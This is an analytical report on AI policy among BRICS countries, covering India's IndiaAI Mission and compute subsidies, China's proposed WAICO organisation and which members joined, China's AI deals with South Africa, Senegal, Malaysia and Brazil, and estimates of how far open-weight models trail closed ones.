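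India also had more self-interested reasons, since a summit of this size attracts investors and raises the host's standing. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended, Modi wrote in *PM Modi on Shaping a Human-Centric Future for AI* (2026), an article published by the Embassy of India, Sweden.

Many Chinese commentators focused on these other reasons. ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026), by Sana Hashmi of the Taiwan Asia Exchange Foundation, reports that they saw India as trying to become a third pole beyond the US–China rivalry. Some saw India's invitation to China as a way to balance closer ties with the United States. Others thought India was seeking visibility while still "structurally distant" from even the second tier of AI powers. The article draws on newspapers and social media, which are a better guide to Chinese opinion than to Beijing's policy.

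### How the Indian model works

India's approach starts from its digital public infrastructure, best known for the identity system Aadhaar and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans, and well over a billion people have one. UPI moves money instantly between accounts at different banks through any approved app. It handled about 20 billion payments in August 2025.

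Companies that use these systems do not have to build their own identity checks or payment networks. But some poor families have lost food rations because fingerprint readers failed, and in 2018 India's Supreme Court restricted private companies' use of Aadhaar on privacy grounds.

The government wants to do something similar for AI. Suppose a startup in Pune wants to let farmers ask about crop insurance by phone, in Marathi, and make a claim. It could go about it like this:

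1. It takes speech recordings and crop data from AIKosh, the national platform for datasets and models.
2. It rents chips at a subsidised price through the IndiaAI Mission.
3. It uses the chips to adapt an existing model that already handles Indian languages.
4. It connects the service to an insurer, which confirms the farmer's identity through Aadhaar, with consent, and pays the claim through UPI.
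5. It launches without an AI licence, although the ordinary laws on insurance, consumer protection and personal data still apply.

The last step reflects India's preference for light regulation. In its November 2025 guidelines, the information technology ministry saw no need for a separate AI law yet and relied mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures. In PMIndia's text of his Rio speech, Modi gave equal weight to addressing concerns about AI and encouraging innovation. He also wanted global standards for checking whether digital content is authentic. The government has been stricter about this at home, and tightened its rules on labelling AI-generated media in February 2026.

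### What the IndiaAI Mission has delivered

The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024. The table combines Modi's February remarks with two reports from the Indian news agency ANI, *IndiaAI Mission* (July 2026) and *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (August 2026). The budget, how it is divided and the hourly price come from a newspaper column by Sahdev (2026), *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind most developers use for AI.

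| Item | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) over five years | March 2024 |
| Share for compute | Over 40 per cent | December 2024 |
| GPUs available | 38,000 | February 2026 |
| Further GPUs promised | 24,000 within six months | February 2026 |
| Price | About 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) per GPU per hour | August 2026 |
| Compute granted | 9.3 million GPU-hours, with 237 projects supported | July 2026 |
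| Foundation models supported | 20 proposals, 12 large and 8 small | July 2026 |
| Shared on AIKosh | Over 7,500 datasets and 270 models | February 2026 |
| Applications | 62 prototypes and 20 in use | August 2026 |

The 20 foundation models are proposals that the government has chosen to support, so they can't all be counted as finished. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, gave Parliament notable examples: two models from the startup Sarvam AI with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech-to-speech model from Gnani.AI, and multilingual models from BharatGen, a publicly funded project.

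On average, each of the 237 projects gets about 39,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 55 GPUs continuously for a month. This would cost about 2.6 million rupees, or less than $30,000. It is enough for a university team to do substantial work, such as adapting a mid-sized model to several languages.

The total of 9.3 million GPU-hours is less impressive, since all 38,000 GPUs running day and night would provide that many in about ten days. The figure probably leaves out much of the work on foundation models, because in 2025 the government promised Sarvam alone 4,096 GPUs for six months, or nearly 18 million GPU-hours. Even so, the number of chips available is a poor measure of how much Indian developers have used them.

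Private companies bid to supply most of the chips, which the government does not own, and the mission pays part of the user's bill. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) counts 14 such companies, one fewer than ANI did in the summer. Its headline suggests that some of this capacity will go to foreign firms, which may well pay more than 65 rupees an hour.

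The state may also become a shareholder in return for subsidised compute. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (2026), the government is set to acquire 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam as part of a $300 million funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion. The stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Taxpayers would gain if Sarvam succeeded, but the government would also have a reason to favour it over its Indian rivals.

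Sahdev thinks the mission spends its money on the wrong things. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, and that chips are nearly worthless after about eight years. In his view, India's real advantage is its languages, 22 of which the constitution officially recognizes, and nobody else will pay to collect good data in most of them.

He is probably right that more money should go to the data, but his confidence about compute looks less justified now. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported in October that Indian AI companies had funding but were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Prices may fall in the long run, but a startup that needs GPUs this winter cannot wait for that. The shortage also makes the 24,000 extra chips more important. Those chips may have arrived late, since Sahdev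 still put the total at "more than 38,000" in early August, two weeks before Modi's six months were up.

### How India's vision differs from China's

India and China both present themselves as champions of developing countries that lack AI. They often use similar language, but their practical arrangements differ more.

| Question | India | China | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the models? | Indian developers with state support, plus foreign open models | Mostly Chinese companies, with some joint development | Developing countries need models they can adapt |
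| Who hosts the data? | Modi wants AI training to respect "data sovereignty" | Xi has not said where his community or cloud platform would keep it | Each country should have a say over its own data |
| Which institution leads? | The UN, summits and existing institutes | WAICO in Shanghai and a BRICS community under Chinese leadership, alongside the UN | The UN should have a central role |
| How far does openness go? | Public datasets and models, and visible safety rules | Open models and a wider "open ecosystem", with no promise of chips | Open-source AI helps development |
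| What do partners have to do? | Take part in voluntary projects and work on common standards | Join WAICO if they wish, send trainees, coordinate some industrial policies | Neither openly asks partners to drop other suppliers |

The agreement on the UN is substantive. In September 2025, at a meeting chaired by India, the BRICS foreign ministers called for AI governance under the UN with a real role for developing countries, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). The New Delhi Declaration also commits members to implementing the Rio statement on AI, according to AIthropology Lab's *开放不等于共享* ("Open does not mean shared", 2026). The declaration mentions India's February summit and the Shanghai conference. Xinhua's summary omits the Rio commitment and the Indian summit.

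India's data rules are less strict than the phrase "data sovereignty" suggests. Its 2023 data protection law generally lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government has restricted transfers to the country concerned. India could therefore lawfully refuse hosting in China while allowing it in the United States, though that would not be neutral.

India's record with identity systems gives a better idea of what it might offer partners. Ethiopia built its national digital identity system on MOSIP, open-source software from an institute in Bengaluru, and runs the system itself, so India cannot switch it off. A downloadable Chinese model offers much the same protection, but a Chinese or Indian cloud platform would not.

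India also has much less to offer in models than China, which already has several that developers around the world use. India can offer experience with digital services and some models for its own languages. People in neighbouring countries also speak a few of these languages, such as Bengali, Tamil and Urdu, but the models are not much use in Brazil or Egypt.

### India's response to Xi and to WAICO

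India has apparently not answered Xi's proposal publicly. According to Deng, Modi and Xi reaffirmed at a bilateral meeting on Saturday that their countries should be partners rather than rivals. Xi announced the community the next day, so this was not a reply to it. Reports of Modi's speech in the Sunday session do not mention an answer either. Jagran reported that evening that, for diplomatic reasons, India shows little enthusiasm for Chinese technology companies.

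India has been nearly as quiet about WAICO. It is not one of the 29 founders, which AIthropology Lab finds notable because India was chairing BRICS at the time and had just held its own AI summit. Staying out was a choice of sorts, but it is weak evidence that India has rejected the organisation, because India could still join later or wait to see what the organisation does.

Leaving China's offer unanswered suits India fairly well. Accepting would annoy Washington and give China credit for leading the group that India was chairing. A public refusal would spoil a summit meant to show that relations with China were improving. The question will be harder to avoid in 2027, when China is chair and can put the community into a draft declaration. India would then have to agree, block it or ask for vaguer wording, which is the usual BRICS solution.

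Indian commentators have been less reserved, and they are divided. Deng reports that the Indian Express saw another option for developing countries besides the closed systems of big American companies. It thought a BRICS scheme could exist alongside India's own programme. The Times of India was more worried about security and dependence.

Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China's open AI proposal* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that open-weight models matter most for the Global South, because a few Californian companies have little commercial interest in its languages and public services. But it warns that systems deciding on loans, diagnoses and welfare depend as much on the principles built into them as on computing power.

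Kotasthane (2026), of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, sharply criticises WAICO in *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last*, calling it a "Belt and Road Initiative for AI", after China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. He thinks its members were already in China's strategic orbit. He is much less worried about Chinese models, and thinks India should use any open-weight model it likes as long as it does not depend on Chinese AI chips.

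### Should India join?

The main argument for joining is cost. Kotasthane says Chinese models sell for a fraction of the price of closed American ones and are not far behind the best. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Deng that Indian developers could adapt open models to local needs rather than start from scratch. He thinks India is strong in software but weaker in infrastructure and manufacturing, and that open models are one of the most feasible places to begin, with possible uses in healthcare and factories.

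All of this is true, but most of it is an argument for using Chinese models, which India can do without joining Xi's community. In January 2025 Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country. Membership would have to offer something more, which might be places on training courses, shared datasets, or help with using AI in factories. It could also give India a say in the community's rules, which China might otherwise write alone. The value of these benefits depends on details that Xi has not given.

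The case against joining starts with mistrust. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. It also began to require government approval for Chinese investment. Hu Zhiyong, who directs a centre for Indian studies in Zhejiang, warned Deng against overstating the near-term prospects, citing political mistrust, India's security checks on Chinese technology and investment, and differences in technical ability. His caution is informative because Global Times, which published it, had reason to prefer optimism.

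India would also risk exchanging one dependence for another. Sagar Vishnoi, an Indian technology analyst whom Deng cites, argued before the summit that moving from Western cloud providers to suppliers elsewhere would not amount to technological sovereignty. His objection applies much more to Xi's cloud platform than to downloaded models.

China might also stop publishing its best models. In July, Kotasthane predicted that Beijing would put export controls on its frontier open-weight models before 1 January 2028, through licences, delayed releases, or limits on size or use. By September, Stan was reporting that Beijing was considering curbs.

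His evidence on censorship is weaker. He writes that a Chinese model answers questions about Tiananmen Square once someone runs it outside Chinese servers, which is only sometimes true. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove its political censorship, which would have been unnecessary if moving it to another server were enough.

Joining the community would still make sense if it turned out to be only a library with training courses, though India would gain less than a smaller country because it already has many capable engineers.

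### How independent is the third way?

India's programme depends heavily on American companies. The mission's chips come from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon Web Services and Google, according to Business Standard, and the US government can restrict these sales. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's imports of advanced chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in May before it took effect, and India had very little to do with either decision.

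American companies also provide much of the cloud computing and investment. In late 2025 Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India over four years and Google $15 billion over five, mostly for data centres and AI. Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses. Microsoft's promised investment is about 16 times the IndiaAI Mission's total budget.

This dependence has already disrupted one Indian company. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft cut off Nayara's access to email and data, even though India did not recognise the sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

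India's models trail as well. China's Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many parameters as Sarvam's largest model. Size is a crude measure of ability, and a small model trained on good Hindi or Tamil data can beat a much larger one at a particular job. But for the hardest work, such as advanced programming or research, Indian users still rely on American or Chinese models. According to one Chinese post that ThePrint describes, India lacks high-quality data, sustained research and control over its computing power.

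Defenders of India's approach can fairly reply that no country is fully independent in AI. The United States relies on Taiwan to make its best chips, and Taiwan relies on Dutch machines. The Indian government also likes to cite a Stanford ranking that puts India third in the world for AI competitiveness, as *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports. The ranking combines many indicators, including research and talent. It is a fair measure of AI activity in India, but India's score is far below those of the top two countries.

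Kotasthane's defence is more convincing because he doesn't claim that India is neutral in every area. He thinks India is clearly on the Western side in chips and minerals. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supply of materials and chips for AI. About a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, many for foreign companies. Models are the only area where India deals with all sides, and he thinks it should, because it can use a country's open weights without adopting the rest of that country's technology.

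UPI is an encouraging precedent for this selective approach. Most UPI payments go through two American-owned apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, but an Indian organisation runs the network and sets its rules, and customers can switch apps in a few minutes. India could likewise treat AI models as interchangeable parts in services it controls. The Pune startup could replace a Chinese model with an American or Indian one and keep its data, its customers and its connection to UPI.

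The comparison works much less well for hardware. A payment network needs ordinary servers, which India can buy from many suppliers, while AI needs advanced chips that very few companies can design and even fewer can make. India plans to make more chips at home. Kotasthane expects a factory in Dholera, Gujarat, to start production towards the end of 2028 and to need another year or two to reduce its share of faulty chips. The factory will make older types of chip, for products such as cars and appliances, so it will not replace the Nvidia GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission.

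## China's AI agreements with South Africa and other developing countries

Unlike most of the larger BRICS members, India has stayed out of WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation in Shanghai. At least six of the eleven BRICS members, including Brazil and South Africa, signed its founding agreement before the summit. By November WAICO had 38 founding members but had not started work. China's deals with individual countries are at different stages, from a planned training centre in South Africa to a government data centre in Senegal that opened in 2021.

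### What governments signed in Shanghai

China proposed WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the founding agreement with representatives of 28 other countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not a UN body, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

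Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres, speaking at the AI conference the next day, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. He also said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That statement was polite to his hosts, but it is also an argument for the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state.

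*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, is the fullest public account of WAICO's tasks. The first priority is to help developing countries build their AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. WAICO is also meant to match countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, and to encourage joint open-source projects. Finally, it is supposed to support the UN's role and help carry out the Global Digital Compact.

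China could benefit the most from the matching service. Chinese companies would probably be the main suppliers, because China is far ahead of the other known founders in AI.

The RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, lists some more technical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), including harmonising technical standards and making different countries' systems work together. Common standards would help a hospital in Kazakhstan replace one supplier's software with another's, if several suppliers can meet them. Whoever drafts the standards will therefore have a lot of influence over what members buy.

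Joining the organisation seems to require very little of a state. CCTV reports that members remain free to work with third parties and that membership places no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that the organisation considers necessary.

The agreement has provisions on WAICO's structure, decision-making and membership, but neither CCTV nor the foreign ministry describes them. If each country has one vote, the smaller members could outvote China. Votes weighted by financial contribution would probably favour China. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, China has about 26 per cent of the votes and can block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. If WAICO works by consensus, its texts may be as vague as those of BRICS.

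Neither account explains who will pay for the organisation. China, as host and main sponsor, may well cover most of the costs at first. That would make membership cheap for poor countries, but WAICO's staff would then find it awkward to criticise a Chinese company's product or tell a member to buy from someone else.

### Which BRICS members have joined

The usual figure of 29 founders was out of date by the time of the summit. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a copy of a Chinese government notice, lists another eight countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Xinhua reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the total at 38 on 9 November, so at least one more country had joined by then.

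The table shows what published accounts establish about each BRICS member.

| Member | Signed by the summit? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, 16 July | Ratified on 6 November |
| Russia | Yes, 16 July | Government accepted the agreement in November |
| Brazil | Yes, 16 July | Signed; no ratification reported |
| Indonesia | Yes, 16 July | Signed; no ratification reported |
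| South Africa | Yes, as a founding member in July | Signed; no ratification reported |
| Iran | Yes, 31 July | Signed; no ratification reported |
| India | No | No signature reported |
| Egypt, Ethiopia | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Saudi Arabia, UAE | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Bizcommunity's *SA, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* calls South Africa one of the founding members. For the four unconfirmed countries, the best clue is the make-up of the first 29 signatories. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. That makes 28, so the Asian total presumably leaves out China. Egypt and Ethiopia could be among the ten African signatories, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the twelve Asian ones.

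The two Gulf states have good reason to hesitate because both want large numbers of American chips. According to a headline on MITSMR Middle East, the United States relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE after the country's support in the Iran conflict. Signing a Chinese AI treaty would not necessarily put the relaxed curbs at risk, but cautious officials in Abu Dhabi might prefer to wait.

At least five of the ten BRICS partner countries have also signed: Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Stan notes that no European Union member was among the original 29.

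Some governments sent much more senior people than others. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, the minister for public-sector management and innovation, who appears in a photograph of the ceremony in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Iran's ambassador to China and Vietnam's chargé d'affaires signed for their countries. Rank does not necessarily reflect enthusiasm, since a government that signs late may use its embassy for convenience.

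When Xi invited BRICS countries to take part in WAICO, most of them were already among its founders. The declaration still did not endorse it. A majority is not enough in BRICS, and India, the chair, had not signed on to WAICO. Stan writes that Xi's pitch "did not carry the room" and quotes the leaders' call for access to AI resources instead, which shows that the ministers' wording on access from May survived into September.

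### From signature to a working organisation

Until a government ratifies or formally accepts the agreement, signing only obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. China was the first country to do so, nearly four months after the ceremony.

Russia followed within two weeks. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

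Under Russia's 1995 law on treaties, parliament must ratify any treaty that makes an international organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. The government accepted the WAICO agreement by decree, which suggests that its lawyers do not expect WAICO's decisions to bind Russia. This would fit CCTV's description of WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, though the text of the agreement would be much better evidence.

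On 9 November Guo was still talking about setting up WAICO and getting it running, and he gave no opening date. China moved faster with the International Organization for Mediation, which opened in Hong Kong in October 2025, five months after governments signed its convention. WAICO's subject is harder, and four or five months is a short time for a new treaty body, so the delay is not a sign of trouble.

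### South Africa and China

South Africa has had more public contact with China on AI this year than most BRICS members, but the results are still modest. In July its science minister, Blade Nzimande, met his Chinese counterpart, Yin Hejun, during the Shanghai AI conference. *South Africa, China Deepen AI and Science Partnership At Global Summit* (allAfrica, 2026), which carries the South African government's account, reports that they explored ways to deepen collaboration. *South Africa, China strengthen AI and scientific cooperation* (People's Daily, 2026) describes the meeting similarly. Both governments wanted the relationship to look close, and ministers can reaffirm a commitment to cooperate without spending anything.

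Nzimande returned to Shanghai in September, when South Africa became the first African country to be Country of Honour at the Pujiang Innovation Forum. On 12 September, the day the BRICS leaders adopted their declaration, news came that he had delivered a letter from President Cyril Ramaphosa praising the friendship between the two countries. SAnews' *President Ramaphosa hails enduring South Africa–China partnership* (2026) presents the forum as an opportunity for new collaborations rather than a contract.

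According to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), Li Xiuquan, a research centre director at a Chinese institute for scientific information, spoke at a conference just before the forum. He said that open-source technology, shared datasets and training from China could make AI resources more accessible to developing countries. Xi offered BRICS nearly the same things two days later. Li's talk did not commit the Chinese government to supply any of them.

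Ramaphosa was in New Delhi. Patel (2026), reporting for the South African newspaper The Citizen, presents him as a supporter of the Chinese plan in the headline, *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*. The summary under the headline is more general and says he called for stronger BRICS cooperation on climate change, AI and sustainable development. The report is still the clearest sign of support for Xi's proposal from another member's leader. No separate meeting between Ramaphosa and Xi at the summit has been confirmed.

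The most concrete project came two months later, on 11 November, when the deputy science minister, Nomalungelo Gina, and China's vice minister of science and technology, Zhang Guangjun, discussed plans for an AI Talent Development and Innovation Centre in South Africa at a forum in Wuhan. The centre would train people and work with Chinese institutions. Preparatory work has begun, and a Chinese technical team is due to visit for a preliminary assessment, according to *South Africa (SA), China widen cooperation in artificial intelligence*, from South Africa's Department of Science, Technology and Innovation.

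The department's announcement includes no budget, site, opening date, company or number of training places. Gina said that South Africa was ready to carry out "the agreements we have entered into", and the two countries made AI a priority when they upgraded their relations in September 2024. But a preliminary assessment usually comes before anyone settles the cost, so it is too early to call the centre funded.

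The training's value will depend a lot on which tools the trainees learn to use. If they adapt open-weight models with PyTorch, a free programming toolkit that developers use worldwide, they can take those skills to almost any employer. If they train mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips and software, their skills will be less useful to employers that use Nvidia chips. South Africa's negotiators could ask for machines with both kinds of chip, which would be a cheap way to avoid depending on Huawei.

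### South Africa's own policy and its American suppliers

South Africa's communications department published a national AI policy framework in August 2024. Its twelve pillars include talent, digital infrastructure, research, privacy and human control of technology. The framework is a planning document without the force of law. The Chinese centre would fit the talent pillar fairly well.

The South African law that matters most to foreign suppliers is probably the Protection of Personal Information Act, which companies have had to follow since July 2021. A company may send personal data abroad only under certain conditions, such as adequate legal protection in the receiving country or the person's consent. The act does not distinguish between Chinese and American suppliers.

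American companies were early to invest in South Africa and have invested heavily. Microsoft opened data centres in Johannesburg and Cape Town in 2019, Amazon followed in Cape Town in 2020, and Google opened a cloud region in Johannesburg in 2024. Amazon has said it will invest another 30 billion rand (about $1.7 billion) by 2029. In March 2025 Microsoft promised a further 5.4 billion rand by the end of 2027. It had also promised to train a million South Africans in AI and other digital skills by 2026. That total will include many people who have taken only a short online course, but the Chinese centre has no published training target.

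The Chinese company Huawei opened a cloud region in Johannesburg in 2019, at about the same time as Microsoft. A South African bank or ministry can already choose between American and Chinese clouds, and some large organisations use more than one.

Ramaphosa seems to want to keep it that way. On 15 November, four days after the meeting in Wuhan, he told a South African delegation in Silicon Valley that South Africa should create its own AI technology, companies and intellectual property instead of consuming other people's, as Xinhua's *South African president calls for homegrown AI innovation* (2026) reports. He did not want the country merely to host foreign infrastructure. He asked the delegation to draft practical initiatives on investment, research, training and public services within 90 days of returning home.

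Ramaphosa sought American partners when South Africa's relations with Washington were poor. The United States had put a 30 per cent tariff on South African goods in August 2025 and boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November. His speech is good evidence that signing a Chinese-led AI treaty did not turn South Africa away from American companies, but weaker evidence that the country will develop its own AI. He said that AI needed more money for advanced computing and reliable, affordable electricity, which South Africa has struggled to provide for most of the past two decades.

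### Senegal, Malaysia and Brazil

One example of a completed infrastructure deal with China is Senegal's national data centre, which the government opened in June 2021 at Diamniadio, near Dakar. It cost about 46 billion CFA francs (€70 million). China provided a loan, and Huawei supplied equipment and technical help. Macky Sall, then president, told the government to move its data there from servers abroad.

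The centre was built to store government data rather than to train AI models, but the same supplier could later sell Senegal AI chips and software. Senegal gained control over where its data is kept, but it took on a debt to one country and came to rely on a company from that country for maintenance. Whether this was a good deal depends partly on how easily another company could take over the equipment, which is hard to judge because such contracts are rarely public.

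In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day or so later without explanation. The trade ministry then described the project as a private initiative that the government had neither developed nor endorsed, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. A week before the announcement, the American government had warned that using these chips anywhere in the world could break its export rules. Malaysia also had large American investments to protect, including $2.2 billion promised by Microsoft and $2 billion by Google.

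Anyone who read only the first announcement would have counted Malaysia as a large customer for Chinese AI chips, which is a good reason to wait for a second source before listing a deal.

Brazil has both small public projects and very large private ones. When Xi visited Brasília in November 2024, the two governments signed a memorandum on a joint laboratory for mechanisation and AI in family farming. In December 2025 TikTok, whose Chinese parent company is ByteDance, promised more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) for a data centre in the state of Ceará, due to open in 2027. TikTok plans to use the centre for its own services. Brazil would get construction work, electricity sales and some technical jobs, but not necessarily computing power for its universities.

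The table sorts these projects by how far they have got. A memorandum counts as signed even if it creates no legal duty.

| Project | Signed | Funded | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Yes, by 38 founders | No budget reported | No |
| AI talent centre, South Africa | Plan only | No sum reported | No |
| National data centre, Senegal | Yes | Yes, with a Chinese loan | Yes, since 2021 |
| Ascend chips, Malaysia | Announced, then withdrawn | No | No |
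| Farming laboratory, Brazil | Yes, a memorandum | Unclear | Unclear |
| TikTok data centre, Brazil | Company commitment | Promised by TikTok | Due in 2027 |

### One supplier or several?

Critics think that agreements like these will gradually tie developing countries to China. Kotasthane makes a version of this argument when he compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative. His claim that the members were already in China's strategic orbit fits Laos and Pakistan fairly well, but Brazil and Indonesia much less well. Vietnam has a long-running dispute with China over islands in the South China Sea.

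Kapoor and Saad, of the Institute for Competitiveness in India, expect AI blocs to form around China and the United States, with WAICO as a possible core of the Chinese one. They expect price to be a major factor in forming these blocs. A health ministry on a tight budget would have reason to choose a cheaper Chinese model even without a treaty. In July, DeepSeek's V4 Pro model cost $0.87 per million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30. A government chatbot that produced a billion tokens a month would cost $870 with the Chinese model and $30,000 with the American one, excluding the cost of processing users' questions.

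Customers attracted by low prices do not necessarily become dependent on the supplier, because a ministry can usually replace a rented AI model. The risk of dependence is greater when one country provides the loan, the equipment and the engineers together, as China did in Senegal.

Kapoor and Saad raise the main objection to their own forecast, which is that many countries may prefer to mix technologies from several providers. There is already plenty of evidence for this. South Africa sent ministers to Shanghai and Wuhan and a delegation to Silicon Valley within a few months. Serpro, the Brazilian government's IT company, sells cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Huawei to government departments. Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement after winning promises of $1.7 billion from Microsoft and $500 million from the Chinese company Tencent for cloud and AI infrastructure.

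They think the superpowers' own behaviour will make this harder. They cite the American export controls of December 2024, a May 2026 licensing requirement for advanced computing exports to Chinese entities outside China, and reports that Nvidia is drawing up a list of approved Asian customers. They also point out that the United States restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

This part of their case is convincing for chips but much less so for models and training. The clearest known example of a supplier's government demanding exclusivity in AI involves the United States. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations under an arrangement that the American government helped negotiate. According to CCTV, WAICO makes no such demand. China can be relaxed about exclusivity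 while its companies are trying to win customers, and it has few advanced chips to spare as leverage for demanding it.

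## Whether open models can give BRICS countries access to AI

Open-weight models give BRICS countries fairly good access to AI models but hardly any to compute. Anyone can download a model that trails the best closed ones by a few months, which is close enough for most public services. The largest open models need servers that cost several hundred thousand dollars and mostly use chips subject to American export rules. A ministry that can't afford the servers can pay a hosting company per use or run a much smaller model on a single chip.

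### Who has the chips, and who uses AI

The figures on computing power are partial and mostly date from 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) collected public reports of large AI computing clusters and placed about 75 per cent of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The other ten BRICS members shared the remaining 10 per cent with the rest of the world, including Europe and Japan. The paper estimated that its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so these shares are rough.

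The Gulf members are catching up quickly. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, which are among Nvidia's most powerful. Each allowance was nearly as many chips as India's whole subsidised pool had three months later. BRICS therefore has its own divide in computing power, and the declaration's wording on access to AI resources includes no call for members with chips to share them.

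Among the members, only China makes models that rival the best American ones. Use of AI is harder to compare. Microsoft estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the UAE used AI in the second half of 2025, against about 16 per cent in both India and China. The estimate is based on activity on Microsoft's own products, adjusted for its market share, so it includes few of the people who use a Chinese chatbot on a phone. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. The two counts differ too much to rank most members, though the UAE's lead is probably real.

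Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has newer evidence on what makes open models hard to use, from a survey of about 1,400 developers. In South Asia, more of them named security, privacy or compliance (39 per cent) or a lack of specialised support (31 per cent) than the cost of infrastructure or compute (28 per cent). Training courses could help with the lack of support, so that part of Xi's offer may be more useful than it sounds. Mozilla's regional results leave out Africa and the Middle East, where six of the eleven BRICS members are.

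### How far open models trail closed ones

According to the newest estimate, open-weight models are three months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open model on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out.

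Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reached a similar result in its autumn report, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. In one test of web page design, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from an American research group, reports a longer gap for cybersecurity than for general ability.

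The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gave the least favorable estimate. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put the model about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, but it committed to a set of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

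Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included two that are not public, and DeepSeek did worse on them. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the questions can leak into its training data. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern in an analysis of 17 tests.

| Measurement | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
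| Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网 | Autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Undated | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Undated | 8 to 10 months |

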